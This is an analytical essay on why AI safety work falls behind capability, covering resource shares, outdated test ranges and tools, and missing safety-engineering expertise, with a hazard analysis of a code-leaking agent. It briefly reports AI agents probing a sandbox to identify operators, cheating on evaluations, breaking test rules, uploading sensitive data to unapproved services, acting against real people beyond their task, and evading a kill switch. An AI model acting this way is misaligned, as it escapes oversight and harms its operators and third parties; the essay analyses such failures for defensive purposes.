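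Philanthropic spending on safety is even harder to measure. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to the company, has committed $25 billion to curing disease and to "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and basic safety research. It promised to invest at least $1 billion of this in the year from March 2026. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI doesn't say how much of either sum will go to safety.

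European rules do little to fill these gaps. The EU's code for the most capable models (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, companies must give the people who manage risks enough staff, money, computing power and access to information to do their jobs. The code sets no minimum share of resources, which avoids rewarding companies for relabelling ordinary work as safety. But an inspector must then judge what is enough, which requires knowing how much work there is to do.

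### What a larger share would buy

Suppose the share is 3.4% and a company decides to raise it. The following illustrative calculation assumes that safety capability is proportional to the share of staff who work on safety, that the total number of staff stays constant, and that the effort required doubles every 3.6 months, which is METR's figure for the growth of time horizons. Nobody has measured how fast the need for safety work grows, and it could be much slower.

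Going from 3.4% to 10% multiplies the effort by 2.94. That is 1.56 doublings, since 2 to the power of 1.56 is 2.94. At 3.6 months per doubling, the increase buys 5.6 months. The general formula is

months gained = doubling time × log₂(new share ÷ old share).

After those months, the ratio of need to effort returns to its level before the increase and keeps growing at the same rate.

| New share of staff | Months gained if need doubles every 3.6 months | Months gained if need doubles every 7.2 months |
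|---|---|---|
| 6.8% | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 10% | 5.6 | 11 |
| One third | 12 | 24 |
| Everyone | 18 | 35 |

Under the faster assumption, even a company that moved all its employees to safety work would gain only about a year and a half. A one-off increase in resources raises the level of safety capability but not its growth rate. Safety's 3.4% share can therefore explain, at best, why that level is low.

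OpenAI's safety research time rose 77% between January and September 2026. If it continued to grow at that rate, it would double about every ten months, which would keep up with the need for safety work only as long as that need grew no faster.

A fixed share can also be a growing amount. If a company's computing power triples each year, a 6% share of it triples too, doubling roughly every 7.6 months. That would fall far behind a need that doubles every 3.6 months but would almost keep pace with one that doubles every 7.2. Whether a constant share is adequate thus depends heavily on how fast the need grows, which nobody knows.

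The illustration applies most directly to safety work that people must repeat by hand for every model, such as designing new tests. Monitoring grows automatically with use. If a monitor uses 20% as many resources as the models it watches, that percentage stays the same when the models do ten times as much work, but this growth doesn't help if newer models are better at evading the monitor. Other work needs doing only once or occasionally, and a burst of extra effort suits jobs of this kind. OpenAI, for example, paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 while it hardened its research environments.

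### What cuts did at NASA and in ordinary firms

Evidence from AI companies is limited because they publish so little. Older industries are better documented, and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia is a common example of what happens when an organisation gives safety too few resources.

Shortly after the space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and struck the left wing. When Columbia returned to Earth on 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that the shuttle programme's budget had lost about 40% of its purchasing power over the previous decade. The programme's workforce, including contractors, had fallen from about 30,000 in 1993 to about 17,500 in 2002. The Board listed schedule pressure and years of resource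 constraints among the organisational causes of the accident.

But more money might not have saved the crew. Foam had been coming off the tank since the first shuttle flight in 1981, before the cuts began, and the Board found foam loss on more than 80% of the missions for which it had usable pictures. NASA had also lost Challenger before the cuts, in 1986. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked three times for images of the wing, and managers did not obtain them. The US military could have tried to take some at little cost to the programme, so a larger budget wouldn't obviously have changed that decision.

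The cuts may still have contributed indirectly to the accident. A programme that loses two-fifths of its people also loses experience, and those who remain have less time to investigate odd results. The shuttle flew dozens of missions without losing a crew while the workforce shrank, which made the cuts look harmless. One accident isn't enough to tell how much they contributed.

The Board cared about who controlled the safety budget as well as how large it was. It wanted an independent engineering authority with the power to approve or refuse exceptions to technical requirements. NASA's headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for the shuttle's schedule or costs. The Superalignment team had no such protection and had to ask for chips from the managers who also supplied everyone else.

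Statistics across many companies include those that had no accident, which a study of a single disaster leaves out. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016), Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw compared injury rates at US firms. They found that injuries rise when firms carry more debt and after sudden drops in cash flow, and fall after windfalls. Because they used several methods to isolate the effect of money, the pattern is unlikely to come only from badly run firms having both more debt and more injuries. Higher injury rates also substantially reduce a firm's value, so firms short of cash seem to cut safety even when the injuries will later cost their owners a lot of money.

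Cohn and Wardlaw's study is good evidence that resources affect safety, and better evidence than Columbia, but it transfers imperfectly to AI. A factory with extra cash can replace a worn machine guard because machine guards are well understood, but for some AI risks there is no equivalent to buy. The firms in the study were also short of money, whereas Anthropic had $131 billion. AI companies run short of chips and experienced researchers, which they can't get quickly however much they pay. The closest parallel to a fall in cash flow may be a quarter in which a company uses most of its chips for a new model. If the parallel holds, safety work should suffer in those quarters and recover afterwards, which a company could check in its own allocation records.

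### When extra staff don't help

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the software engineer Fred Brooks observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Experienced staff have to stop working to teach the newcomers, and a bigger team spends more time coordinating. Doubling a team from 25 to 50 people raises the number of pairs who might need to talk to each other from 300 to 1,225.

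Training newcomers can take so much of their colleagues' time that a team gets less done for a while. Suppose a team of 25 doubles in size, and each newcomer at first does a fifth of a normal job and takes up two-fifths of a colleague's time. The team gains the work of five people but loses the work of ten, so it gets less done than before it hired anyone. This matters more when the need for safety work grows quickly. On the faster assumption in the table, doubling the staff covers 3.6 months of growth in that need, so if hiring and training take four months, the need will have more than doubled before the new staff are fully useful.

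Safety researchers also need computing power to run experiments. If OpenAI had given the Superalignment team another 25 researchers but no more chips, each person would have had half as much computing power, and ambitious experiments would have been even less feasible. Access to computing power also held up alignment research in August 2026, when OpenAI paused a significant number of research jobs until it could move them to more secure systems. The company prioritized safety and alignment jobs, but they still had to wait. During those weeks, another security engineer would probably have done more for alignment research than another alignment researcher. New staff help most when they relieve the tightest constraint, which a manager can't identify from a percentage of headcount.

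Safety teams can also lack authority. Aleksander Mądry led OpenAI's work on catastrophic risks until July 2024, when the company reassigned him. A former senior employee told Obsolete that at one point Mądry had been the only person there in a safety role with any real power. If that was right, hiring more analysts would have produced more warnings, but managers could still have ignored them.

Companies can get around some of these limits by paying outsiders. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million to The Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million that typically awards each research project between £50,000 and £1 million. OpenAI said it contributed because nobody yet knows which approaches will last, so the field needs work independent of its own. Outside researchers don't take up staff time the way new hires do, but they usually can't study the company's unreleased models.

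The sums are small compared with spending on computing. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it spends as much as its grant in less than an hour and a half. Many researchers also seem to want such funding. When OpenAI offered $2 million for independent research on AI and mental health, it received more than 1,000 applications.

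## Testing the tooling explanation

Extra staff and chips help less without good tools. According to the tooling explanation, safety teams work with tests, logs and software that suited last year's models, and the same teams would keep up if they had better ones. The explanation must also account for why capability teams in the same companies don't have the same problem. One possible reason is that tools for building models improve through constant use, while many tools for checking models become outdated as the models advance.

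### How safety tools go out of date

Test environments are the tools that most visibly become obsolete. They are simulated workplaces or computer networks where testers can watch a model attempt something dangerous without giving it access to real systems. An environment can rank models only while some of them fail. The security company Irregular evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, and the model averaged 100% on simulated network attacks. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had already averaged 94%, so those tests can reveal little about the next model.

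A test can also go out of date while its tasks stay hard. Testers usually cap the number of tokens (word fragments) that a model may use on a task, and a low cap can stop a capable model before it finishes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), working with Irregular, found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens on hacking tasks as typical test settings allow. Across seven benchmarks, larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25%, according to The Decoder. AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains that the caps also affect how fast AI appears to be progressing. Raising a cap requires no new science, but it costs more and makes new results hard to compare with old ones.

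Logs record what a model did during a test. Testers need them because a pass rate shows only how often the model succeeded. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that two models with similar pass rates may differ in how often they do something disruptive or misreport their progress. Bugs in the test software can also distort the score. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, and someone who looked only at pass rates could have mistaken that cheating for skill. But logs get longer as models do more. A person can read the record of a ten-minute task but needs software to pick out the passages worth reading in a record of many hours' work. AISI has released two tools for analysing logs, Inspect Scout and Transect.

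In automated auditing, one AI model plays a user or sets up a scenario, and another grades how the tested model responds. A company can easily upgrade this tool by replacing either model with a newer one. But someone then has to check any new grader against human judgment, and a change in scores may come from the grader rather than the tested model.

Other infrastructure, which runs the tests and isolates the model, becomes less reliable as models get better at probing it. In April 2026, AISI described putting an AI agent in a sandbox, or isolated environment, on its own research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out AISI's name, inferred a human operator's identity and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. Such clues matter partly because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

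### Why capability tools keep up better

Every training run tests the tools for building models. If the software that spreads the work across thousands of chips has a fault, the run slows down or stops, expensive chips sit idle, and engineers soon notice. Once they fix the fault, the next run avoids it.

Safety tools can fail without anyone noticing. A monitor that misses misbehaviour produces the same clean report as a monitor with nothing to find, and a sandbox with a hole works normally until an agent uses it. Someone has to look for these faults, which takes time from the team's other work.

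Capability teams' benchmarks also wear out, but those teams can fall back on other measures, such as how accurately a model predicts text. Some safety tools do improve with use. OpenAI tests its new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, so its collection of tests grows with each round. These tests protect against the return of old weaknesses, but not against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

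The contrast is therefore one of degree, and it rests on how the tools work, not on measurements of how quickly each kind improves.

### Five months to build, five hours to solve

The best illustration of the problem is Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising or testing attacks. No model completed an easier range, The Last Ones, until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did in April 2026. AISI then built a series of harder ranges, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and, unlike AISI's earlier ranges, no weakness planted for models to find.

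The institute took five months to design, build and secure the range, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs between 10 and 13 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

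The five months were useful because the range clearly separated GPT-5.6 Sol from the two newer models and gave AISI evidence for OpenAI's view that both newer models reach the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Both succeeded every time, but they differed in speed and cost. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. But AISI can't tell from these results how much harder a network would have to be to stop either model.

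The test also had a setup error that gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the designers intended. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that AISI will correct this in the next version and test models from both outside and inside the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits. The range had automated defences but no people responding to the attack, its software lacked the latest security updates, and AISI had turned off one Windows protection because it worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines.

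That last problem probably goes back to an early design decision. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that the institute had chosen nested virtual machines because they gave it so much control over the simulated network. He also explained why good ranges are scarce. Some existing ones suited AI systems from the early 2020s, and others trained people to spot one particular weakness. A lack of available engineers can also contribute to the shortage, since most of those who could build something more realistic were busy defending real networks, which Ghanem thought was "probably a good thing".

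AISI may have been too late with Zero Energy. If it began work on the range after its April results, it can't have finished before September, and OpenAI was already testing Astra in August.

### How far models advance during a build

If a test takes L months to build, and a capability doubles every D months, the capability grows during the build by a factor of

2^(L/D).

At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, capability grows 1.2-fold during a one-month build, 2.6-fold during a five-month build and tenfold during a one-year build. This is only an illustration, because METR's time horizons don't measure how hard a network is to break into.

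AISI estimates its own doubling time for autonomous AI cyber capability, based on short hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the November 2025 estimate as 8 months and the February 2026 estimate as 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

| Length of build | Growth if D = 3.6 (METR, software) | Growth if D = 4.7 (AISI, February 2026) | Growth if D = 8 (AISI, November 2025) |
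|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 months | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 12 months | 10 | 5.9 | 2.8 |

The institute's measure is also becoming less useful. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, using no more than 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps this cap because success rates without it are too high to calculate a time horizon. By comparison, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens.

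A test must also stay hard after it is built. Suppose designers spend five months building a test and want it to last a year after that, so they must aim 17 months ahead. If they expect capability to double every 8 months, they will make the test hard enough for models 4.4 times as capable as today's. But if capability doubles every 4.7 months, models will reach that level in ten months, and the finished test will last five months instead of twelve. Building the same test in three months instead of five would recover only two of the seven lost months.

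Bad forecasts can therefore do more damage than slow building. AISI raised its forecasts throughout 2026 and the models still beat them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report. Designers could allow for low forecasts by making tests much harder than they expect to need, but a test that every model fails can't rank models either.

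Such a test may also give little warning before models start to pass it. The Last Ones has 32 steps. If a model had to complete them all without retrying any, a 90% success rate per step would let it finish about 3% of the time, and a 99% rate about 72% of the time. Real agents can retry, so this exaggerates the effect, but it shows how a modest gain in reliability could turn near-certain failure into regular success. AISI can see progress earlier on The Last Ones by counting completed steps. That is harder on Zero Energy, which has no planted route and therefore no fixed list of steps to count.

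### Sharing the software

Some of this work only needs to be done once. Anyone who tests AI agents needs software to run the tests, keep the agents isolated and record what they do. AISI found that each team tends to build much of this software from scratch. In May 2024 it released Inspect, a free toolkit for building and scoring evaluations. A companion collection now has more than 200 ready-made evaluations, and METR has built its own testing platform on Inspect.

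In June 2026 the institute added the Engineering Playbook, a guide to the rest of its testing system, including the code it could share. The guide has five parts: Evaluate (writing and scoring tests), Isolate (containing the model), Connect (managing access to models from different companies), Run (giving researchers computers and data) and Scale (running very large models).

The best evidence of time saved comes from Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. After a trial of Inspect, Apollo abandoned its own software, citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves". Apollo estimated this saving rather than measuring it, the estimate appears in AISI's own announcement, and the trial itself took three months. But Apollo now builds all its new evaluations on Inspect, so it presumably thinks the change was worth it.

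Zero Energy still took five months, although AISI had already had Inspect for about two years. Ghanem's talk suggests that this was because Inspect's ready-made environments were mostly simple networks in which every machine could reach every other, so the institute had to build realistic ranges separately. Shared software saves time on the parts that tests have in common, but much of the time needed for a realistic test is spent on parts specific to that test.

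### Having AI build the tests

Automation might help with that part. Software can already assemble a network from standard parts, but Ghanem warned that the result usually lacks a coherent story, in which a clue on one machine matters elsewhere. Language models should be better at this than older software, but none of the ones METR tried has designed an evaluation that its staff found useful.

Replacing the tasks in an existing test is easier than designing a new one. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Testers can again rank models with the rebuilt version. But the new tasks may not be harder. The model may have seen some of the old flaws during training, in which case testers will have to keep replacing the tasks.

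AI can also check a test for mistakes before anyone relies on it. In July 2026, AISI published a case study on using frontier models to look for errors in the setup of its own research platform. A similar check might have found the error in Zero Energy. The median run cost $168, so a few trial attempts would have cost very little compared with five months of work.

Even much faster test-building may not close the gap, because the formula depends only on the ratio of L to D. If AI halves the time it takes to build a test but also halves the doubling time of capability, models advance just as far during each build as before. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed within a year, AI would have to make test-building more than twice as fast to narrow the gap.

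### Which failures better tools would have prevented

One failure at AISI seems at first to show a clear need for better tools. In August 2026, the institute reported that AI agents in a cyber evaluation had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI tightened limits on internet access, added monitoring while tests run, and reviewed how it designs evaluations and their environments before resuming most of its testing around the start of October. Real-time monitoring might have let staff stop the agents sooner.

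But AISI had published a toolkit for isolating agents a year before the incident. It had given these agents internet access to match what a real attacker would have. Although the missing monitor was a tooling problem, allowing the access was a matter of process and judgment. OpenAI's narrow monitoring before July 2026 was also a choice, since the monitor already worked.

OpenAI's uncertainty in August about whether Astra was "Critical" supports the tooling explanation better. In OpenAI's framework, one way for a model to reach that threshold is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Here people knew what they wanted to measure, and a range like Zero Energy would have given them relevant evidence months earlier. That evidence might not have changed much, though, since OpenAI slowed the release anyway.

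Better measurement tools help less when people disagree about what should count as success. METR could see that GPT-5.6 Sol was breaking the rules of its tests, but people would still have to decide whether to count those attempts as failures or successes, however good the logging software was.

For other questions, nobody knows what to test. A model passes Zero Energy if it gains control of the target, but there is no agreed pass mark for whether a model will stay honest when it thinks nobody is checking. AISI's tool optstop saves computing power by ending an evaluation once the result is precise or stable enough, but it can't correct an evaluation that measures the wrong thing.

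## Testing the training and expertise explanation

Deciding what to test takes knowledge that software can't supply. According to the training explanation, AI companies employ many people who understand machine learning but too few who have learned safety engineering, the discipline of working out in advance how a system could cause harm and how to prevent it. This would help explain why capability work hasn't suffered in the same way. The leading AI companies grew out of machine learning research, so their founders knew how to recognize good researchers and where to find them. They had less reason to know experienced safety engineers from industries such as oil refining.

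"Lack of training" can mean that a company never hired anyone with the relevant expertise, or that its existing staff haven't practised what to do when something goes wrong. New hires can supply missing expertise fairly quickly, but practice requires drills, simulators and time away from other work.

### Robinson's complaint about OpenAI

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had worked there for three and a half years, led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In the essay, which thezvi quotes at length, he wrote that as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft fly safely, running nuclear reactors without a meltdown, or helping the financial system grow without collapsing. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear plants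 or busy airports, with enough planning and layers of protection that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster. He didn't think this would be enough, because he regards alignment as an unsolved science problem.

This is one person's impression of a company with thousands of employees, but someone who oversees safety reports for 12 launches presumably deals with most of the teams that do safety work. If OpenAI had employed a group of former reactor engineers on those teams, Robinson would probably have met them. OpenAI could have answered by naming a few. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that, instead of discussing whom it hires, the company replied that it keeps its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial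 minds’* adds that the company is working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring.

Joshua Achiam, who also works at OpenAI, conceded more. He wrote that the core of the critique was correct and that AI safety hadn't sufficiently adopted safety engineering practices from other fields. In his view, practices that had worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents. In the passage thezvi quotes, he didn't endorse the larger claim in the title of Robinson's essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*.

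Robinson said the need for outside experts is new because today's systems are far more dangerous than those of six months ago. thezvi disagrees, arguing that companies have to prepare for models they don't have yet. A reactor engineer who joins an AI company must first learn how people there build and use models. If that takes six months, a company that starts recruiting when the danger appears will be at least six months late.

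Experts from Robinson's three fields have also failed to prevent disasters. Boeing employed plenty of aviation safety engineers when it designed the 737 MAX, and Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff found the weakness that later destroyed the bank. Their expertise was clearly not enough, but it may still be necessary, depending on what these experts can do that a good AI researcher can't.

### One hazard analysis, step by step

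A safety engineer might begin with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed and later set out in a handbook with John Thomas. Engineers use it in aviation, rail, defence and the car industry. In an older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they divide a system into parts or steps and examine how each could fail. They use STPA to look for commands and decisions that could be dangerous, including when every part works as designed. STPA reflects Leveson's view that safety is a property of the whole system.

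*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an AI agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and has access to confidential code. A simpler version of this case shows the steps. Suppose an agent fixes bugs for a company and can read the company's code, run programs and browse the web. The security team sets its permissions. An automated monitor alerts an on-call engineer to suspicious activity, and the engineer can stop the agent.

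The analysts first name a **loss**, an outcome the company can't accept. Here, the loss is that outsiders obtain the company's confidential code. A **hazard** is a condition of the system that will lead to the loss if circumstances are bad enough. Here, the hazard is that the agent sends sensitive data outside the company. The analysts then reverse the hazard to get a first **constraint**, that the agent must not send sensitive data outside the company.

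Thinking of that constraint took no specialist knowledge, and it is useless until someone works out who will enforce it and how. The analysts therefore draw a diagram of who or what can give commands to whom, and what information comes back. They then check each command for **unsafe control actions**. A command can be unsafe because nobody gives it, because somebody gives it in the wrong situation, at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or because it lasts too long or not long enough.

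| What goes wrong | Giving the agent access to code | Stopping the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody does it | An engineer in a hurry lends the agent a personal password, which opens far more than the agent needs | The agent keeps sending code out |
| Someone does it in the wrong situation or way | The agent gets all the company's code when it needs one folder | The agent is halfway through changing a live system and leaves it broken |
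| Wrong time or order | Access begins before anyone has switched on logging | The code has already left |
| Wrong duration | Access continues after the agent has finished the job | The agent restarts automatically before anyone has investigated |

Next, the analysts ask how each of these could happen. The engineer might stop the agent too late because the monitor sent its alert to a channel nobody reads at night. The engineer might also have seen the alert and assumed the agent was uploading test results, as it does every evening. Or the monitor may have worked and the engineer may have pressed "stop" at once, but the button was designed to close only the agent's session, so a program the agent had started on another machine still sent the code out.

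Each story leads to a more useful constraint. If nobody acknowledges an alert within five minutes, the system must stop the agent automatically. The agent may upload files only to a short list of approved addresses, so that a leak no longer looks like normal evening activity. The stop command must end every program the agent has started and cancel every password it has created. Engineers can test the stop command by letting an agent start a harmless program on another machine, pressing "stop" and checking whether the program is still running.

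Robinson's essay mentions a recent incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Depending on what the fault was, someone might have found it by asking beforehand exactly what the switch would stop.

These constraints apply no matter why the agent leaks the code. It might be following an instruction that somebody hid on a web page, pursuing a goal of its own or making a mistake, and the company would need a working stop command in each case.

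A clever AI researcher could come up with everything in the table, but the method makes people go through every command, including the dull ones. Mylius found that company safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but don't describe a systematic way to find hazards. Companies may do more than they publish. He also cites a pilot at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months applied STPA to the reliability of the company's services. They concluded that doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That estimate may be generous, because it is easier to see how incidents could have been prevented after they happen. But the pilot took less than a year of one person's work, and even one major incident could cost Google far more than that work.

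### Trials on machine learning

Shalaleh Rismani and her co-authors have done much of the research on using these methods for machine learning. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewer spent about five minutes introducing each method, STPA and FMEA, and asked how they might apply to systems the interviewees knew.

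The interviewees liked the structure, and many wanted to use such methods earlier in development. They also saw obstacles. A product manager thought companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person". A research scientist had found it very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire machine learning system, which STPA's diagram requires. Others doubted that the methods would suit a language model with no defined use.

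None of the interviewees had expertise in safety engineering, so their views were first impressions. This also supports the training explanation, because their companies relied on them to assess risk. But they described problems that a course in safety engineering wouldn't have solved. Product teams were rewarded for launches and often saw risk work as a delay. Rismani and colleagues also summarise an earlier study in which Martelaro and colleagues drew on eight interviews and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools can't readily support machine learning. The obstacles they listed included weak incentives, the pace of the industry and a tendency to underestimate the work.

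In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) then applied both methods to a text-to-image product, after talking to 15 artists and eight people who develop or evaluate such models. For the stage at which a company prepares its training data, FMEA identified 22 possible failures and STPA identified 22 unsafe control actions. Both methods showed that a filter for removing foreign words might also remove new English words that particular social groups use. STPA also identified problems between teams. For example, the team responsible for ethical risks might send its filtering requirements too late for the product team to use them.

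Each analysis took the lead author 10 to 12 hours. Four of the authors had some training or practice in the methods, and none had ten years of experience in safety engineering. The study doesn't show that acting on the lists would have prevented any harm, and most of the problems on a long list can be trivial. But if people with modest training can produce a plausible list in two working days, the expertise isn't very scarce, and companies could have obtained it if they wanted to.

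In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on software that warns of sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin injector, and text-to-image models. The basic steps worked for all three but needed some changes. For example, it wasn't always clear who controlled whom. Doctors using the sepsis software nominally make the decisions, but if a hospital requires them to use it, the software constrains what they decide.

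The three systems also shared a hazard that traditional STPA doesn't usually consider, because people have mostly used it on machines with fixed abilities. Retraining, updates or wider use can change what an AI system does faster than anyone changes the safeguards. An analysis of an AI agent may therefore need revision whenever the company replaces the model, whereas one of an aircraft may stay useful for years. These revisions would be manageable at 12 hours each, but much harder if a thorough analysis took two people five months.

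### Texas City

Older industries offer better evidence about training, because investigators have established what the operators knew and had practised. On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

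The US Chemical Safety Board (2007) found that the refinery had cut its central training staff from 28 to eight. The refinery had no simulators for practising start-ups, which are infrequent and unusually dangerous. An operator who had practised might have compared the flow of liquid into the tower with the flow out and realised that the tower had to be filling up, whatever the instruments showed.

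At one point the level gauge showed less than 10 feet of liquid, and falling, when the tower held more than 150 feet. A separate high-level alarm didn't sound. One person at the control board was running three units, and some operators had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 or more days in a row. The vent stack released the overflow straight into the air, whereas a flare would have burned it off safely.

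Better training might well have prevented the explosion, but so might a working alarm, a second person at the control board or a flare. The training cuts also came during years of cost-cutting, so the training explanation for Texas City is partly a resourcing explanation. The accident is still a good example of an execution shortfall, since refinery engineers knew how to start such a unit safely and teach others to do the same.

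### Three Mile Island and the industry's response

Training was also a central issue at Three Mile Island. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Pennsylvania nuclear plant stuck open and the reactor began losing cooling water. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They concluded from other readings that the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

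A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny found that the operators' training at Three Mile Island was "greatly deficient" and paid too little attention to serious accidents. But the commission also found that operators at another plant had made a similar mistake in 1977, without serious consequences. Thirteen months before the accident, an engineer at the company that made both reactors wrote a memo urging it to send operators clear instructions. No new instructions followed. Training would have been a good way to pass on his warning, but only if somebody had decided to include it.

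Later that year, the US nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends teams to inspect plants, circulates the lessons of incidents and accredits training programmes. The government regulator also tightened its requirements, including those for simulators. According to industry figures, unplanned automatic shutdowns at a typical US reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. This decline is stronger evidence than a single accident because it covers a whole industry before and after a change. It doesn't isolate the effect of training, though, because plants were also improving their control rooms, equipment and maintenance.

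Training didn't solve everything. In 1987 the regulator shut down the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The operators were licensed and presumably already knew they had to stay awake. Joseph Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), his history of INPO, that the institute had criticised the plant for years, but its managers didn't fix the problems until the shutdown forced a change.

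An AI version of INPO would face difficulties that the original didn't. A reactor runs in much the same way for decades, so a simulator stays useful and a lesson from one plant usually applies at others. A drill for containing this year's agents may be out of date next year. Most US utilities in 1979 also had regional monopolies and lost little by telling one another about their mistakes, while AI companies compete for the same customers. But INPO's example is encouraging in that the utilities created it within a year of the accident, without waiting for a complete science of how people make errors.

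### Whether the old methods fit AI

A sceptic could reply that nuclear engineers at least knew what a reactor was supposed to do. Inherited methods work best when engineers have a specification of the system and know how its parts fail. Nobody writes a specification of everything a language model can do, and users often discover abilities that its developers missed.

This is a serious problem for FMEA. Its users score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. A failure that scores 9 for severity and 5 for difficulty of detection totals 90 if its likelihood score is 2, but 360 if it is 8. One scientist in the 2022 interviews said that for some risks you can't tell whether the probability is 10% or 90%, which would make such a ranking close to arbitrary.

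STPA needs a reasonably complete diagram, even though it doesn't need probabilities. An agent that discovers an unknown flaw in the company's software can act along a path that isn't on the diagram. In the bug-fixing example, the agent might break the program that restricts its uploads. Analysts can add "the restriction fails" to their list and plan a second barrier, but they can't list every way an agent more skilled than they are might get through both.

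Some people conclude that companies have to learn by releasing models. OpenAI calls its version of this "iterative deployment", which The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) describes as releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, regrets helping to spread the idea. In posts that thezvi quotes, he agrees that companies should learn from experience what they can't learn any other way, but he objects to releasing products with known flaws when this speeds up shipping rather than learning.

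Many of the known flaws are ordinary, and fixing them doesn't require predicting how a model will behave next. They concern who has access to what, whether anyone keeps a record, and whether anyone checks the record before acting. OpenAI's narrow monitoring before July 2026 was one such flaw. When GPT-5.6 Sol uploaded sensitive data to unapproved services, a rule restricting uploads to approved addresses could have blocked at least some of them.

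*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) is a small example. It presents an AI tool that performs hazard analysis, then applies STPA to the tool itself. The hazards included three that an accountant would recognise: an unlogged call to the model, two documents that come from different versions of the model without anyone noticing, and a report emailed with unresolved errors.

This is a good reply to the sceptic, but it also weakens the training explanation, because someone at the company is more likely to have known how to prevent an ordinary failure. AI companies already employ security engineers, who learn about access and logging early in their careers. OpenAI hardened its research environments in two weeks in August, too little time to train a new workforce, so people with the necessary skills must already have been available.

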